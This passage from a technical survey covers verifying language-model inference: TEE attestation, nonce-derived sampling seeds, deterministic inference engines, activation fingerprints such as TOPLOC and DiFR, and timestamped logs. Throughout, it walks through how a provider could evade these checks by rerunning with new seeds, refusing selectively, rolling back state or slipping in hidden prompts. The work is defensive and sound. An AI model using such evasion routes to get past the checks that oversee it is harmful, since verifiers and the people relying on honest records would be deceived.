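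- Whenever the verifier accepts evidence containing a nonce, the verifier issued that nonce earlier.
- The verifier never accepts evidence with the same nonce twice.

If an attacker resends an old record, the verifier will reject it. But a nonce alone does not stop a compromised machine from passing the challenge to an honest machine and presenting the honest machine's evidence as its own. Sasaki and colleagues' protocol also prevents this, using a key that the protected programs can derive only if they are on the same machine. In their prototype, setting up an attested connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection.

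The letting company could satisfy both replay properties and still cherry-pick. After receiving the tenant's nonce, it could run the model 50 times with a different seed each time, have the nonce copied into all 50 reports, and send the tenant only the record it prefers. Both properties would still hold, because the tenant issued the nonce before the runs and accepts only one record that contains it.

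*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a nonce for this purpose. The TEE signs the nonce along with the rest of the record, and the verifier checks that it matches the one the verifier issued for the session. But the signed data do not include a sampling seed, so the signature does not show how the program chose one.

### Tying a record to one request

A fresh record may still belong to someone else's request. In *AEX*, the client can send a nonce N, which goes into a hash of the request. Leaving out some formatting details, the hash is

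request commitment = SHA-256(R, B, N)

where R is the part of the request that the client wants to cover and B describes which part that is. The signed statement links this commitment to a hash of the answer. If two tenants ask the same question with different nonces, their commitments differ, so the company cannot give the second tenant the first tenant's record.

The client chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only the fields it names. In the last case, the hash also includes a list of the named fields missing from the request, so an intermediary can't secretly add a temperature setting that the client named but left unset. When an intermediary rewrites a request with the client's approval, *AEX* requires it to sign each change and keep the same nonce, so the client can follow its request from one step to the next.

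The nonce also protects privacy. Without it, the same request always gives the same commitment, so someone who sees the commitment to a short question could guess the question by hashing likely candidates.

*AEX* makes the nonce optional. Even with one, the client has to detect replays itself, by checking when the issuer signed the statement or keeping a list of used nonces. The client can also mark the signed statement as required, in which case a service that cannot supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

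*AEX* states that the signature does not show whether there were hidden prompts, whether the answer is true, or which weights and hardware produced it.

The signature also doesn't show how many answers the provider generated. If an answer is streamed (sent piece by piece), the issuer can sign checkpoints along the way, which let the client detect later changes to the text already sent. But the provider could have finished 50 runs and picked one before it started streaming.

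### Fixing the sampling seed

Suppose a record contains a nonce and, separately, a sampling seed of 1234. If the company chose the seed, it may have tried seeds 1 to 1233 first and rejected the answers. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the program only copied it into the report. If the client chose the seed, the company can't pick among seeds this way. But if the client always asks for 1234, the company can find out in advance which questions will produce answers it likes.

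A seed derived from a fresh nonce avoids both problems. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives a rule for deriving one. *Sable* is a system that uses cryptography, not a TEE, to prove that a particular model produced a particular text. Its seed is

r = SHA-256("seed" ‖ n_c ‖ C_W ‖ SHA-256(x) ‖ policy)

The symbol ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The client's nonce n_c is 256 bits long, C_W is a commitment to the model's weights, and x is the prompt. The policy consists of the temperature, the maximum answer length and the tokens at which the model must stop.

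To draw token number t, the system hashes r together with t and keeps 30 bits of the result, which it treats as a fraction between 0 and 1. It gives each candidate token a whole-number weight in proportion to its probability. For example, three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 get weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. If the fraction is 0.70, the system multiplies it by 6,157 and rounds down to 4,309. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the system picks the second.

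If the letting company runs the model again with the same nonce, it gets the same r, fractions and tokens. *Sable* uses only whole-number arithmetic, so numerical noise cannot change the result as it might on an ordinary server. Fifty runs all give the same answer, so the company's chance of a "No" stays at 5%. A hardware-attested service could also seed its sampler from the nonce, but the verifier would have to read the measured code to confirm that it does.

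The rule limits the company to one draw only if the company controls none of the inputs to the hash. If it could add a hidden sentence to the prompt, or shorten the maximum length by one token, it would get a new seed and another draw. Solberg prevents this by having the client take the weight commitment from a public registry, never from the server. The client also converts the prompt into tokens itself and must receive the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt the server adds. It rejects a proof about a sequence with a hidden beginning. The verifier also checks the policy before it examines the rest of the proof.

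One nonce can cover a batch of prompts. The hash then includes all of them, so if the company left out or replaced a single prompt, the draws for the whole batch would change.

If the model's weights are public, the client could also abuse the rule by trying many nonces on its own machine and sending the one that produces the most embarrassing answer. Anyone who reads the record later would have to trust that the client didn't do this.

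*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system in which the client and the server each supply a nonce. The client's nonce has at least 128 bits and prevents the provider from replaying an old response along with its proof. The server adds a fresh 256-bit nonce for each attempt, which also affects the sampling, so clients can't probe the model's internal scores by sending the same nonce repeatedly.

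But a provider that dislikes an answer can replace its own nonce and try again. Song explicitly excludes this from the system's guarantee, along with small changes to the output by a provider that has already run the full computation. The system is designed to catch providers that save money by doing less work than they promised, and cherry-picking means doing more. This is a serious gap for a verifier worried about cherry-picking, because trying 50 server nonces brings the company's chance of getting a "No" back to 92%.

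At temperature 0, there is no random draw for a nonce to fix. Solberg notes that a server may then save its proof and reuse it if the prompt is repeated, which is harmless because a new proof would contain the same answer. In a hardware-attested record, a nonce still shows, even then, that the signature is recent.

A verifier could avoid the problem of seeds by asking for temperature 0, but the result may not represent what customers receive at a higher temperature. At temperature 0, the letting company's model would answer "Yes" every time, and the verifier would not learn that one tenant in 20 gets a "No".

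### A challenge that changes the model

A verifier's challenge can also change the computation. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check whether someone has tampered with the weights of small language models that run on local devices, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. The verifier is the central authority that installed the model. Each device has a TEE with little memory, and the attacker can change the weights outside it. An attacker with an intact copy of the model could also compute the correct responses to likely tests in advance and return them while the device ran a corrupted model.

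To make prepared responses useless, the test works like this:

1. The verifier sends the device a random token and sends its TEE a secret seed.
2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and changes them relative to their current values, so any tampering remains.
3. The device runs the changed model once on the token.
4. The TEE hashes the values from the model's last hidden layer together with the final probabilities, and signs the hash.
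5. The verifier makes the same changes to its own intact copy, runs it on the same token and compares the hashes. The TEE then restores the device's original weights.

The changes have to alter the output enough that the attacker can't predict it. If two outputs are unrelated, about 50% of their bits differ. In tests on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, changing 100 weights altered about 25% of the output bits, and the share levelled off at about 30% once the TEE changed 700 weights. These were the lowest figures from 1,000 repetitions. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy, which for a bit that flips with probability p is

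H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At 30% this gives 0.88, while a fair coin toss would give 1. The last hidden layer has at least 512 values even in small models, so Alsharkawy and colleagues conclude that an attacker could not realistically guess the whole output.

The comparison can also reveal damage to the weights. In experiments, it detected a flip of the most significant bit in one randomly chosen weight about 70% of the time, and it detected seven flipped bits every time. It was up to 127 times as fast as hashing the entire model.

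A prover cannot cherry-pick results from the test, because a single pass through the model on a fixed token involves no random draw. But the test checks only the device's weights. The signed hash does not cover the replies that customers receive, so an operator whose device passes could still generate 50 replies and show one. The verifier also needs its own copy of the model, so an outsider cannot use this method to check a company's private model.

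### Refusing until a nonce suits

A seed rule like the one in *Sable* gives the prover one draw per nonce, but the server can decline to answer and wait for another nonce. Solberg points out that this is possible at any temperature above 0. The letting company would run the model, see a "Yes", and report an error. The tenant would probably try again with a fresh nonce, giving the company another draw. If the tenant allows ten fresh nonces, the chance of a "No" rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

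This selective refusal is easier to notice than private reruns, because the client sees each failure. Solberg first suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt. If the model gives an answer 5% of the time, a company holding out for that answer would need 20 nonces on average, and so would refuse 19 times. A client who logged those refusals would know that the final record was not an ordinary sample.

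The count is harder to interpret if honest servers also fail. In *Sable*, some inputs push an intermediate value outside the range the system can handle, and an honest server must then give up. If the weights are public, the client can confirm this by running the computation itself. Song sets a target for honest services of at most one failed proof in about a million responses. If a service met that target, even two failures in a row on the same prompt would be hard to explain as accidents.

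Counting refusals helps only those who see them. Suppose the company obtains its "No" on a tenant's tenth nonce and later shows the record to a regulator. The regulator sees one nonce and one answer, with a valid link between them. The regulator would need the tenant's log of failed requests to discover the nine refusals.

Solberg also suggests that clients send a nonce only if the server is committed to answering. The company would have to make this commitment before it could see which answer the nonce produced. A commitment can't physically force a server to reply, so breaking it must have a consequence. For example, if the tenant treats silence as a "Yes", the company gains nothing by refusing, and its chance of a "No" returns to 5%.

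### Programs that keep count of their own runs

The program in the TEE could also number its runs, so that a record marked "run 37" would reveal 36 earlier ones, or it could refuse to answer the same nonce twice. Both methods need data that survives a restart, and a TEE usually has to save such data on a disk that the machine's owner controls. Encryption and signatures stop the owner from reading or altering the data, but the owner can still supply an older copy.

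*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) analysed this problem for protected programs in general and called it a rollback attack. The attacker gives the program saved data that are genuine but out of date, so it continues as if nothing had happened since they were saved. A password checker might lose the record of a password change, and an inference program might lose the record of 49 runs. In a replay, by contrast, the attacker resends an old message to a program whose memory is intact. A verifier's nonce guards against replay, but it does not restore the records lost in a rollback.

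A program can guard against the reuse of old saved data with a hardware counter that can only go up. It raises the counter at each step, saves the new value with its data, and rejects any saved data with a lower value. But if the machine crashes after the counter goes up and before the program saves its data, no saved copy will ever match and the program cannot continue. The security chips of the time were also slow, since their specification required them to support only one counter increase every five seconds. Writing to their protected memory once a second would have worn it out in less than 28 hours.

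*Memoir* instead keeps a short summary of all the requests the program has received in protected memory. After a crash, the owner may restart the program from an earlier state, but only with the same request it received in that state before. The program must also be deterministic, so it takes any random numbers from a protected seed. A repeated request then produces the same response, and the owner learns nothing new by going back. Parno and colleagues checked the design's safety with machine-verified proofs and measured an added delay of 76 milliseconds per request.

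Deriving the sampling seed from the verifier's nonce has a similar benefit. If the model must give the same answer to the same nonce, the program doesn't need to keep a record of which nonces it has already answered. The verifier has to rely on that record if the program chooses a new seed each time.

The owner can also get around a run count by starting several copies of the program. Fifty copies could each produce a record marked "run 1". In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues treat this as another form of rollback. They argue that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, and their defence for Intel's SGX uses several processors. A verifier who relies on a run number therefore has to check how the program protects the count across restarts and whether other copies kept their own counts.

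## How closely does a fixed seed determine the output?

Deriving the sampling seed from the verifier's nonce limits the prover to a single draw only if the same seed always produces the same text. Ordinary servers don't guarantee this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. At that temperature, there is no random draw.

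If the letting company can rerun a request with the same nonce and get a different answer, it can still cherry-pick answers. A mismatch with the verifier's own rerun also would not prove that the company cheated.

### Where the differences come from

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

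A GPU splits each long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. The software chooses how to split the sum by selecting a kernel, a small program for one operation. This choice often depends on the batch, the set of requests the server is processing together. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used inference engine, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

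The grouping also differs between reading a whole text at once and writing it token by token. Different GPU generations add different numbers of products in one step, and *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the inference engine as another source of variation.

Most of these tiny differences don't change the text, because most random draws land well inside one token's range. Suppose the letting company's model has written "The tenant may leave early" and is choosing between "if", "unless" and "after", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. In a second run on a busier server, rounding raises the score for "if" by 0.001.

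| | Quiet server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "if" | 2.000 | 2.001 |
| Range of "if" at temperature 1 | 0 to 0.66524 | 0 to 0.66546 |
| Number drawn from the seed | 0.66530 | 0.66530 |
| Token chosen | "unless" | "if" |

Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers now diverge. One might continue "unless the rent is in arrears" and the other "if the landlord agrees". The two boundaries are about 0.0002 apart, so a draw falls between them roughly once in 4,500 tokens. If every token had a gap of that size, about one 500-token answer in ten would contain such a draw. At temperature 0, the answers diverge in the same way when the two highest scores are nearly equal.

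### Comparing the output with a reference run

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR allows for this noise by measuring how far each token is from the one the verifier expected. It suits engines such as vLLM, which add seeded random noise to the scores and choose the highest total. This gives every token the same probability as a draw from ranges would. If z_i is the score of token i, T the temperature and g_i the noise that the seed produces for that token, the total is

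a_i = z_i + T × g_i

The verifier recomputes these totals on a trusted copy of the model and calculates

d = a_best − a_claimed

where "best" is the token with the highest total and "claimed" is the provider's token. If they are the same, d is zero. If the verifier's total for "if" is 3.41 and its total for "unless" is 3.40, a provider that wrote "unless" gets a d of 0.01, which looks like rounding. A d of 2 does not. The verifier caps extreme values, averages d over many tokens and compares the average with those of known honest runs.

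Instead of generating the answer again, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the model in one pass. It checks each token given the provider's preceding text, so an early mismatch doesn't make every later token look wrong. Models typically process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

Activation-DiFR compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. Each token has thousands of them, so the provider compresses them into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix agreed in advance. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. This can detect differences in the calculations even when both runs choose the same token.

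Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. Their honest runs used two types of GPU, alone or in groups of four. The dishonest or faulty runs had one change each:

- weights stored with 4 bits per number instead of 16
- an 8-bit cache for the model's intermediate results on earlier text
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
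- the wrong seed
- a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32

The table below gives accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a faulty batch of tokens looks more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The last column counts only settings that raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest batches, and guessing still gives 0.5 there. These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

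| Change | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC, false alarms below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 0.9976 | 0.9302 |
| 8-bit cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |
| Wrong seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9976 |
| Wrong seed | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 0.8669 | 0.5060 |
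| Temperature 1.1 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |
| Temperature 1.1 | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 0.8756 | 0.5074 |

The wrong-seed rows matter most to a verifier worried about cherry-picking. Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR to detect a compressed model, but at a low rate of false alarms it can't tell whether the provider used the right seed. If the letting company runs the genuine model 50 times with different seeds, all 50 answers have genuine activations. Only Token-DiFR tests whether the text came from the agreed seed.

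Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because the verifier accepted runs on both GPU types as honest, which widened the range of normal scores. When Karvonen and colleagues compared runs that used the same GPU type and software, they detected even this change within a few thousand tokens. For the two smaller models, they detected every change they tested with nearly perfect accuracy, whether or not the hardware matched.

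### TOPLOC's compact proofs

TOPLOC also checks activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, noticed that rounding mostly disturbs small activations and leaves large ones alone. Their method works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, along with their positions.
2. It finds the polynomial that passes through these 128 points. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take up 256 bytes, and a number needed to decode them brings the proof to 258 bytes. Storing every activation for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000.
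3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at those positions.

A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC accepts a proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close where the exponents agree.

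Ong and colleagues tested honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on different GPUs and with different software for one of the main calculations. In the worst case, 28 exponents differed. When they added a hidden system prompt, at least 67 differed, even when the prompt was only a short instruction to praise tacos. When they swapped the model, including with Llama 3.1 70B, at least 125 differed. The method also detected a provider that computed with 16 bits instead of 32, and it made no errors in any of these tests.

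The margin is much narrower for smaller changes. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit calculations look similar to 16-bit ones, and that slight prompt edits or a little extra training would be harder to detect. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, when the provider and verifier used different GPUs, detecting an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 took 32 bytes per token with TOPLOC and 7.25 with Activation-DiFR.

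TOPLOC doesn't check the sampling either. If a provider had a cheaper model write the text and the advertised model compute the activations for it, the proof would pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers the organisers did not control, therefore combines TOPLOC with a separate check on sampling.

### What the verifier must have

All three methods require the model's weights and the exact prompt. Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC also require the provider's fingerprints or proofs. Token-DiFR requires no extra data from the provider's calculations, but the verifier must know the seed, the temperature and other settings, and how the provider's software turns a seed into noise.

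A small mistake about the prompt can make a correct model look faulty. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the reference model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

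An outsider can't run any of these checks alone on a company's private model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the client rerun parts of the model inside a TEE and check that the results match within a tolerance, so the provider might not have to hand over its weights.

### The choice that the tolerance leaves

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's exactly when the seed was shared, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* similarly estimates from its experiments that noise left more than one possible token at about 2% of positions, usually two.

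How much noise helps a prover depends on the answer. Suppose the tenant's answer is the single word "Yes" or "No", and the seed gives "No" 5% of the time. If noise leaves the choice open in another 2% of cases, the company can present a "No" at most 7% of the time. With a free choice of seed and 50 runs, the probability would be 92%.

A longer answer gives the company more versions to choose from. A 500-token answer would have about ten open choices, and with two candidates at each, the verifier would accept about 2^10, or 1,024, versions. If the answer lays out reasoning before its conclusion and 5% of the versions end in "No", the company has about 50 of those to choose from. The 2% rate of open choices is an average over ordinary prompts, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* does not establish whether someone could find prompts with a much higher rate.

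The verifier also can't reject every answer that contains an unlikely token. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scoring method gave about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens are spread evenly, about 39% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. A verifier who allows one per answer would also accept an answer in which the provider replaced one decisive word. Averaging over thousands of tokens reduces false alarms, but the result then applies to a batch of answers and provides little evidence about any one of them.

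A TEE limits this freedom in a way that comparing texts cannot, because the measured program chooses each token itself and the company can't pick its preferred version from the 1,024. The company can only rerun the request when the server is busier or quieter and see whether the rounding changes the output. Removing that option too would require a server that gives the same output under any load.

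### The disagreement over determinism

Karvonen and colleagues think exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also treats some noise as unavoidable. It reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API diverged at a small number of positions.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports more optimistic results from running unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs. With the conditions held fixed, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions involved certain kernels for compressed weights, which add partial results in whatever order they finish. Among the models tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking varied between runs for this reason.

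Cankaya's explanation is that most inference is deterministic but sensitive to its conditions. A verifier can reproduce it exactly if the provider records five things:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the format the server used
3. how the server divided the model among GPUs
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size each time the model ran

If the server reads some prompts while writing answers to others, it must also record the length of each request in the batch and whether it was reading that request's prompt or writing its answer. The verifier doesn't need the other customers' prompts, because in Cankaya's tests the number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did.

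The verifier may not need the same hardware as the provider. Cankaya wrote software that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one component of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. The software is slow, but the verifier can check a random sample. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. So far the software works only for NVIDIA chips, and only for models that use all their weights for every token, whereas many of the largest models use only some.

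The two sides agree that the same prompt and seed can give different answers on a busy server, but they differ over how much a verifier can expect to know about the server. Karvonen and colleagues consider a customer comparing several companies with different hardware and software, while Cankaya considers governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, where the inspected party has to keep detailed records.

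A hardware-attested record is closer to the second case. It can already identify the GPU, the software and the weights, and the measured program could add the batch size. But this would only make the answer reproducible. A company that can influence the batch size can still try several sizes and present the answer it prefers, and the verifier would reproduce that answer exactly.

### Servers that give the same answer under any load

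Since September 2025, engineers have been building inference engines whose results don't depend on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels that caused this dependence and got 1,000 identical answers from Qwen3-8B, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%. vLLM and SGLang soon offered similar modes. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that required determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, which may explain why companies mostly used these modes for debugging and verification.

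These modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the complete lists of token scores from repeated runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's special mode matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of the special modes in vLLM and SGLang produced some mismatches in each kind of test. Mismatched scores often leave the text unchanged, but they can change which token is picked when the choice is close.

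One of their tests compared the scores from generating an answer token by token with those from reading the finished answer in one pass, the shortcut that Token-DiFR and TOPLOC use. With one vLLM configuration on Gemma, only 5 of 384 pairs matched. A verifier of such a server would have to repeat the full computation token by token or keep accepting small differences.

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, whose output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They used verification software to prove that batching and stored results cannot change Vosti's scores, assuming that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special modes, but more slowly than SGLang's and than the normal mode of either engine.

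The slowdown from making inference deterministic has shrunk quickly. *CoRun* (2026) fixes the shape of the calculation by padding the batch and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than engines with batch-independent kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and proves that the scores stay identical if each request keeps its place and the kernels repeat their calculations exactly. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported that their system, Detent, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. With fixed seeds, Detent reproduced answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B exactly, whatever else was in the batch.

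Detent can keep using fast kernels because it fixes certain settings before the service starts, and its guarantee holds only while those settings stay the same. A company that could change the settings between runs might get a different output, so the verifier would need the measurement or the record to include them. Exact integer arithmetic, as in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), avoids this problem and gives identical results even on different hardware.

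*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that combines a deterministic engine with TEEs. The client signs a request that fixes the software, GPU type, driver, sampling settings and seed. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer. If someone disputes the answer, a group of verifiers reruns the request inside TEEs and compares the two texts byte by byte. The operator loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of the group confirm its answer. The comparison needs no tolerance for small differences, and an operator that ran the same request 50 times would get the same answer each time.

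## What does a record made without a live challenge show?

Seeds and deterministic servers help a verifier who can send a challenge before the model runs, but many people see a record only afterwards. A tribunal may read the letting company's answer about clause 4 a year after the tenant received it, when the server no longer exists. Non-interactive attestation suits these readers because the prover publishes the record once, and anyone can check it at any time without contacting the prover.

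Jin and colleagues designed their guardrail records to work without a live challenge. Their intended users are spread across many platforms, and no single auditor has everyone's trust. Each user can check a record offline with the public code, the texts and Amazon's public key. Publishing a record doesn't make forgery easier, because a forger would still need the hardware's private key.

The Intel token in the sample record expires five minutes after Intel issues it. A live service should reject an expired token, but the tribunal, checking later, needs to know whether the token was valid when the record was made, so it needs a date it can trust.

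### What a stranger can infer

Suppose an outside verifier receives one of Jin and colleagues' records, in the version that hashes both the prompt x and the response r. The record contains no nonce from the verifier. If the checks succeed, the verifier knows that the recorded run happened.

One run can settle some questions. If a company says its model never tells tenants to ignore a court order, one genuine record of it doing so refutes the claim, even if someone ran the model 10,000 times to get that record. But one run is poor evidence of what the model usually says, because the verifier doesn't know how the company selected it.

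The hash of x and r doesn't show when the run took place. Amazon's attestation documents include the time of signing, so an outside verifier who trusts Amazon's clock can at least date the signature. The reports that AMD and Intel processors sign have no such field.

The record also doesn't show how often the company ran the prompt or what the other runs produced, and extra runs are cheap. At the speed and price Jin and colleagues measured, renting the TEE machine for 1,000 responses costs about 15 cents, plus the fees for the model.

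### What the tenant can pass on to the regulator

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, give a simple mathematical description of what such hardware does. The machine's owner sends the processor a program and an input. The processor runs the program in isolation and signs the result with its secret key sk:

outp = prog(inp)

σ = Sign_sk(prog, outp)

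The signature σ covers the program and the output but does not identify the person who asked, and one processor can serve everyone. The record is transferable in the sense that a regulator who receives the program, the output and σ from the tenant can repeat the tenant's check and get the same result.

The signed pair leaves out the input, so a program has to copy the prompt, or a hash of it, into its output for readers to know what the question was. The pair also leaves out the time and the number of earlier runs, so a regulator can't recover either from σ.

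Transferability complicated Pass and colleagues' security proofs. Such proofs usually replace real messages with invented ones and show that an attacker can't tell the difference. Nobody outside the processor can invent a message with a valid signature, so Pass and colleagues had to build backdoors into the protected programs to make the proofs work. The same property makes a signed record useful as evidence, because the tenant could not have made it up.

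Pass and colleagues also warn against treating the processor as a perfect trusted third party. For example, it can't generally stop one side from learning the result of a joint computation and keeping it from the other. They prove that this protection, called fairness, is impossible for computations in general if only one side has a secure processor, even one with a trusted clock. The letting company and its tenant are in this position, and selective refusal is an example of the resulting unfairness.

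The company and the tenant could still agree on a random seed that neither chose, because two parties can flip a coin fairly even if only one of them has a secure processor. But a third person who hears about the result later would have to trust that they flipped only once.

### Why one verifier's nonce does not reassure the next

A nonce has the same weakness. Suppose the tenant picks 32 random bytes, the company's program derives the sampling seed from them, and the signed record contains them. The tenant knows that the company couldn't have predicted those bytes and that she sent only one nonce. The regulator can't verify either fact from 32 random-looking bytes and a valid signature.

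The record would look the same if an employee of the company had posed as a tenant, sent 50 nonces and kept the record with the best answer. It would also look the same if the company had tried 50 nonces in advance and told a cooperative tenant which one to send. Like the tenant, the regulator can verify the signature, but the regulator can't verify where the nonce came from. If the tenant signed the nonce, the regulator would know who supplied it, but not how many others the tenant had tried.

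The regulator can sometimes reasonably trust the first verifier. A tenant who wanted to leave early has no reason to help the company obtain a "No", but a consultant whom the company pays to test its model might have one. If nobody neutral was present, the record needs something that every reader can check in place of the nonce.

### Dating a record

The simplest addition is a date from an outside timestamping authority, since many TEEs have no clock that a reader can trust. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard for timestamping, someone sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority signs the hash together with the current time. The signature proves that the record existed by then. Timestamped records also stay credible if someone later steals the hardware's signing key, because the thief can't get a timestamp from before the theft for a forged record.

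A timestamp gives the latest date at which the record could have been made, and an epoch identifier can give the earliest. RFC 9334 describes a scheme in which a distributor sends a new identifier to all participants at regular intervals, and the program includes the latest one in its evidence. If nobody could predict the identifier, the evidence must have been made after its release. Many verifiers can share one identifier, so they don't each have to send a nonce and remember it. They normally accept the last few identifiers, because messages take time to arrive. Someone reading the record a year later would also need an archive of past identifiers and their release times.

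If a record contains an identifier from 2:00 p.m. and has a timestamp of 2:05 p.m., the reader knows that the program made the record in those five minutes. But at 2.8 seconds per response, the company could have run the model 107 times in that period, which would give it a 99.6% chance of finding an answer that appears in 5% of runs.

If a deterministic program derived its seed from the identifier, repeating the same prompt within the hour would give the same answer. But the identifier changes every hour, so the company could try 24 times a day, which gives it a 71% chance of getting a "No" within a day. To rule this out, the reader would need to know that the company had committed in advance to a particular hour.

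### Publishing the approved configuration first

A company can also cherry-pick among configurations. It could try ten system prompts, then declare the one that gave the best results its official prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a public log that prevents this for a funding agency.

The agency wants to keep its model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't write proposals to suit them. When it adopts a policy, it publishes in the log a signed list of hashes covering the approved model, the scoring criteria, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. An auditor can later compare the measurement of a run with this list, so the agency can't change its criteria after seeing the scores and claim it had always used the new ones.

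For each evaluation, the software first removes hidden text and other material that could carry secret instructions to the model. The evaluation then produces a signed bundle containing hashes of the original proposal, the cleaned version and the full model input, along with the output, the measurement and an RFC 3161 timestamp. The bundle goes into an append-only log built on a Merkle tree, where anyone can detect a later change or deletion.

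An applicant or appeals board with the bundle, the published list and the manufacturer's certificates can check that:

- the signature leads back to the manufacturer
- the measurement matches the approved list
- the output matches its hash
- the evaluated proposal is the one the applicant submitted
- the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute

The attestation report also contains a nonce, but the TEE produces that report when it starts up, before any evaluation. The five checks don't use the nonce, and an applicant who appeals months later didn't send it.

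The design's list of threats leaves out repeated runs. An agency that disliked an applicant could run the approved model on the same proposal ten times and log only the lowest score. If the model scored the proposal below the funding threshold in 20% of runs, the chance of at least one low score would be 89%. That record would still pass all five checks. A verifier can detect deletions from the log, but each bundle leaves the TEE before it is logged, and the design doesn't describe anything that forces the agency to log every run. Two bundles for one proposal would look suspicious, but only if the agency logged both.

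The published list is also only as independent as whoever maintains it. Under the design, a regulator, a standards body or a group of interested parties should maintain the list, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

### Committing before anyone chooses the checks

Sometimes a verifier checks only a sample of a computation. The prover must then fix its data before it learns which parts the verifier will check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, apply this rule to networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs and may save money by running a smaller model. The method doesn't use TEEs. It has three main steps:

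1. The computer that runs the model makes a Merkle tree of the model's internal values, signs the root and registers the signature on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain.
2. The system picks the positions to check with a verifiable random function. This is a calculation with a secret key whose result others can't predict but can verify afterwards.
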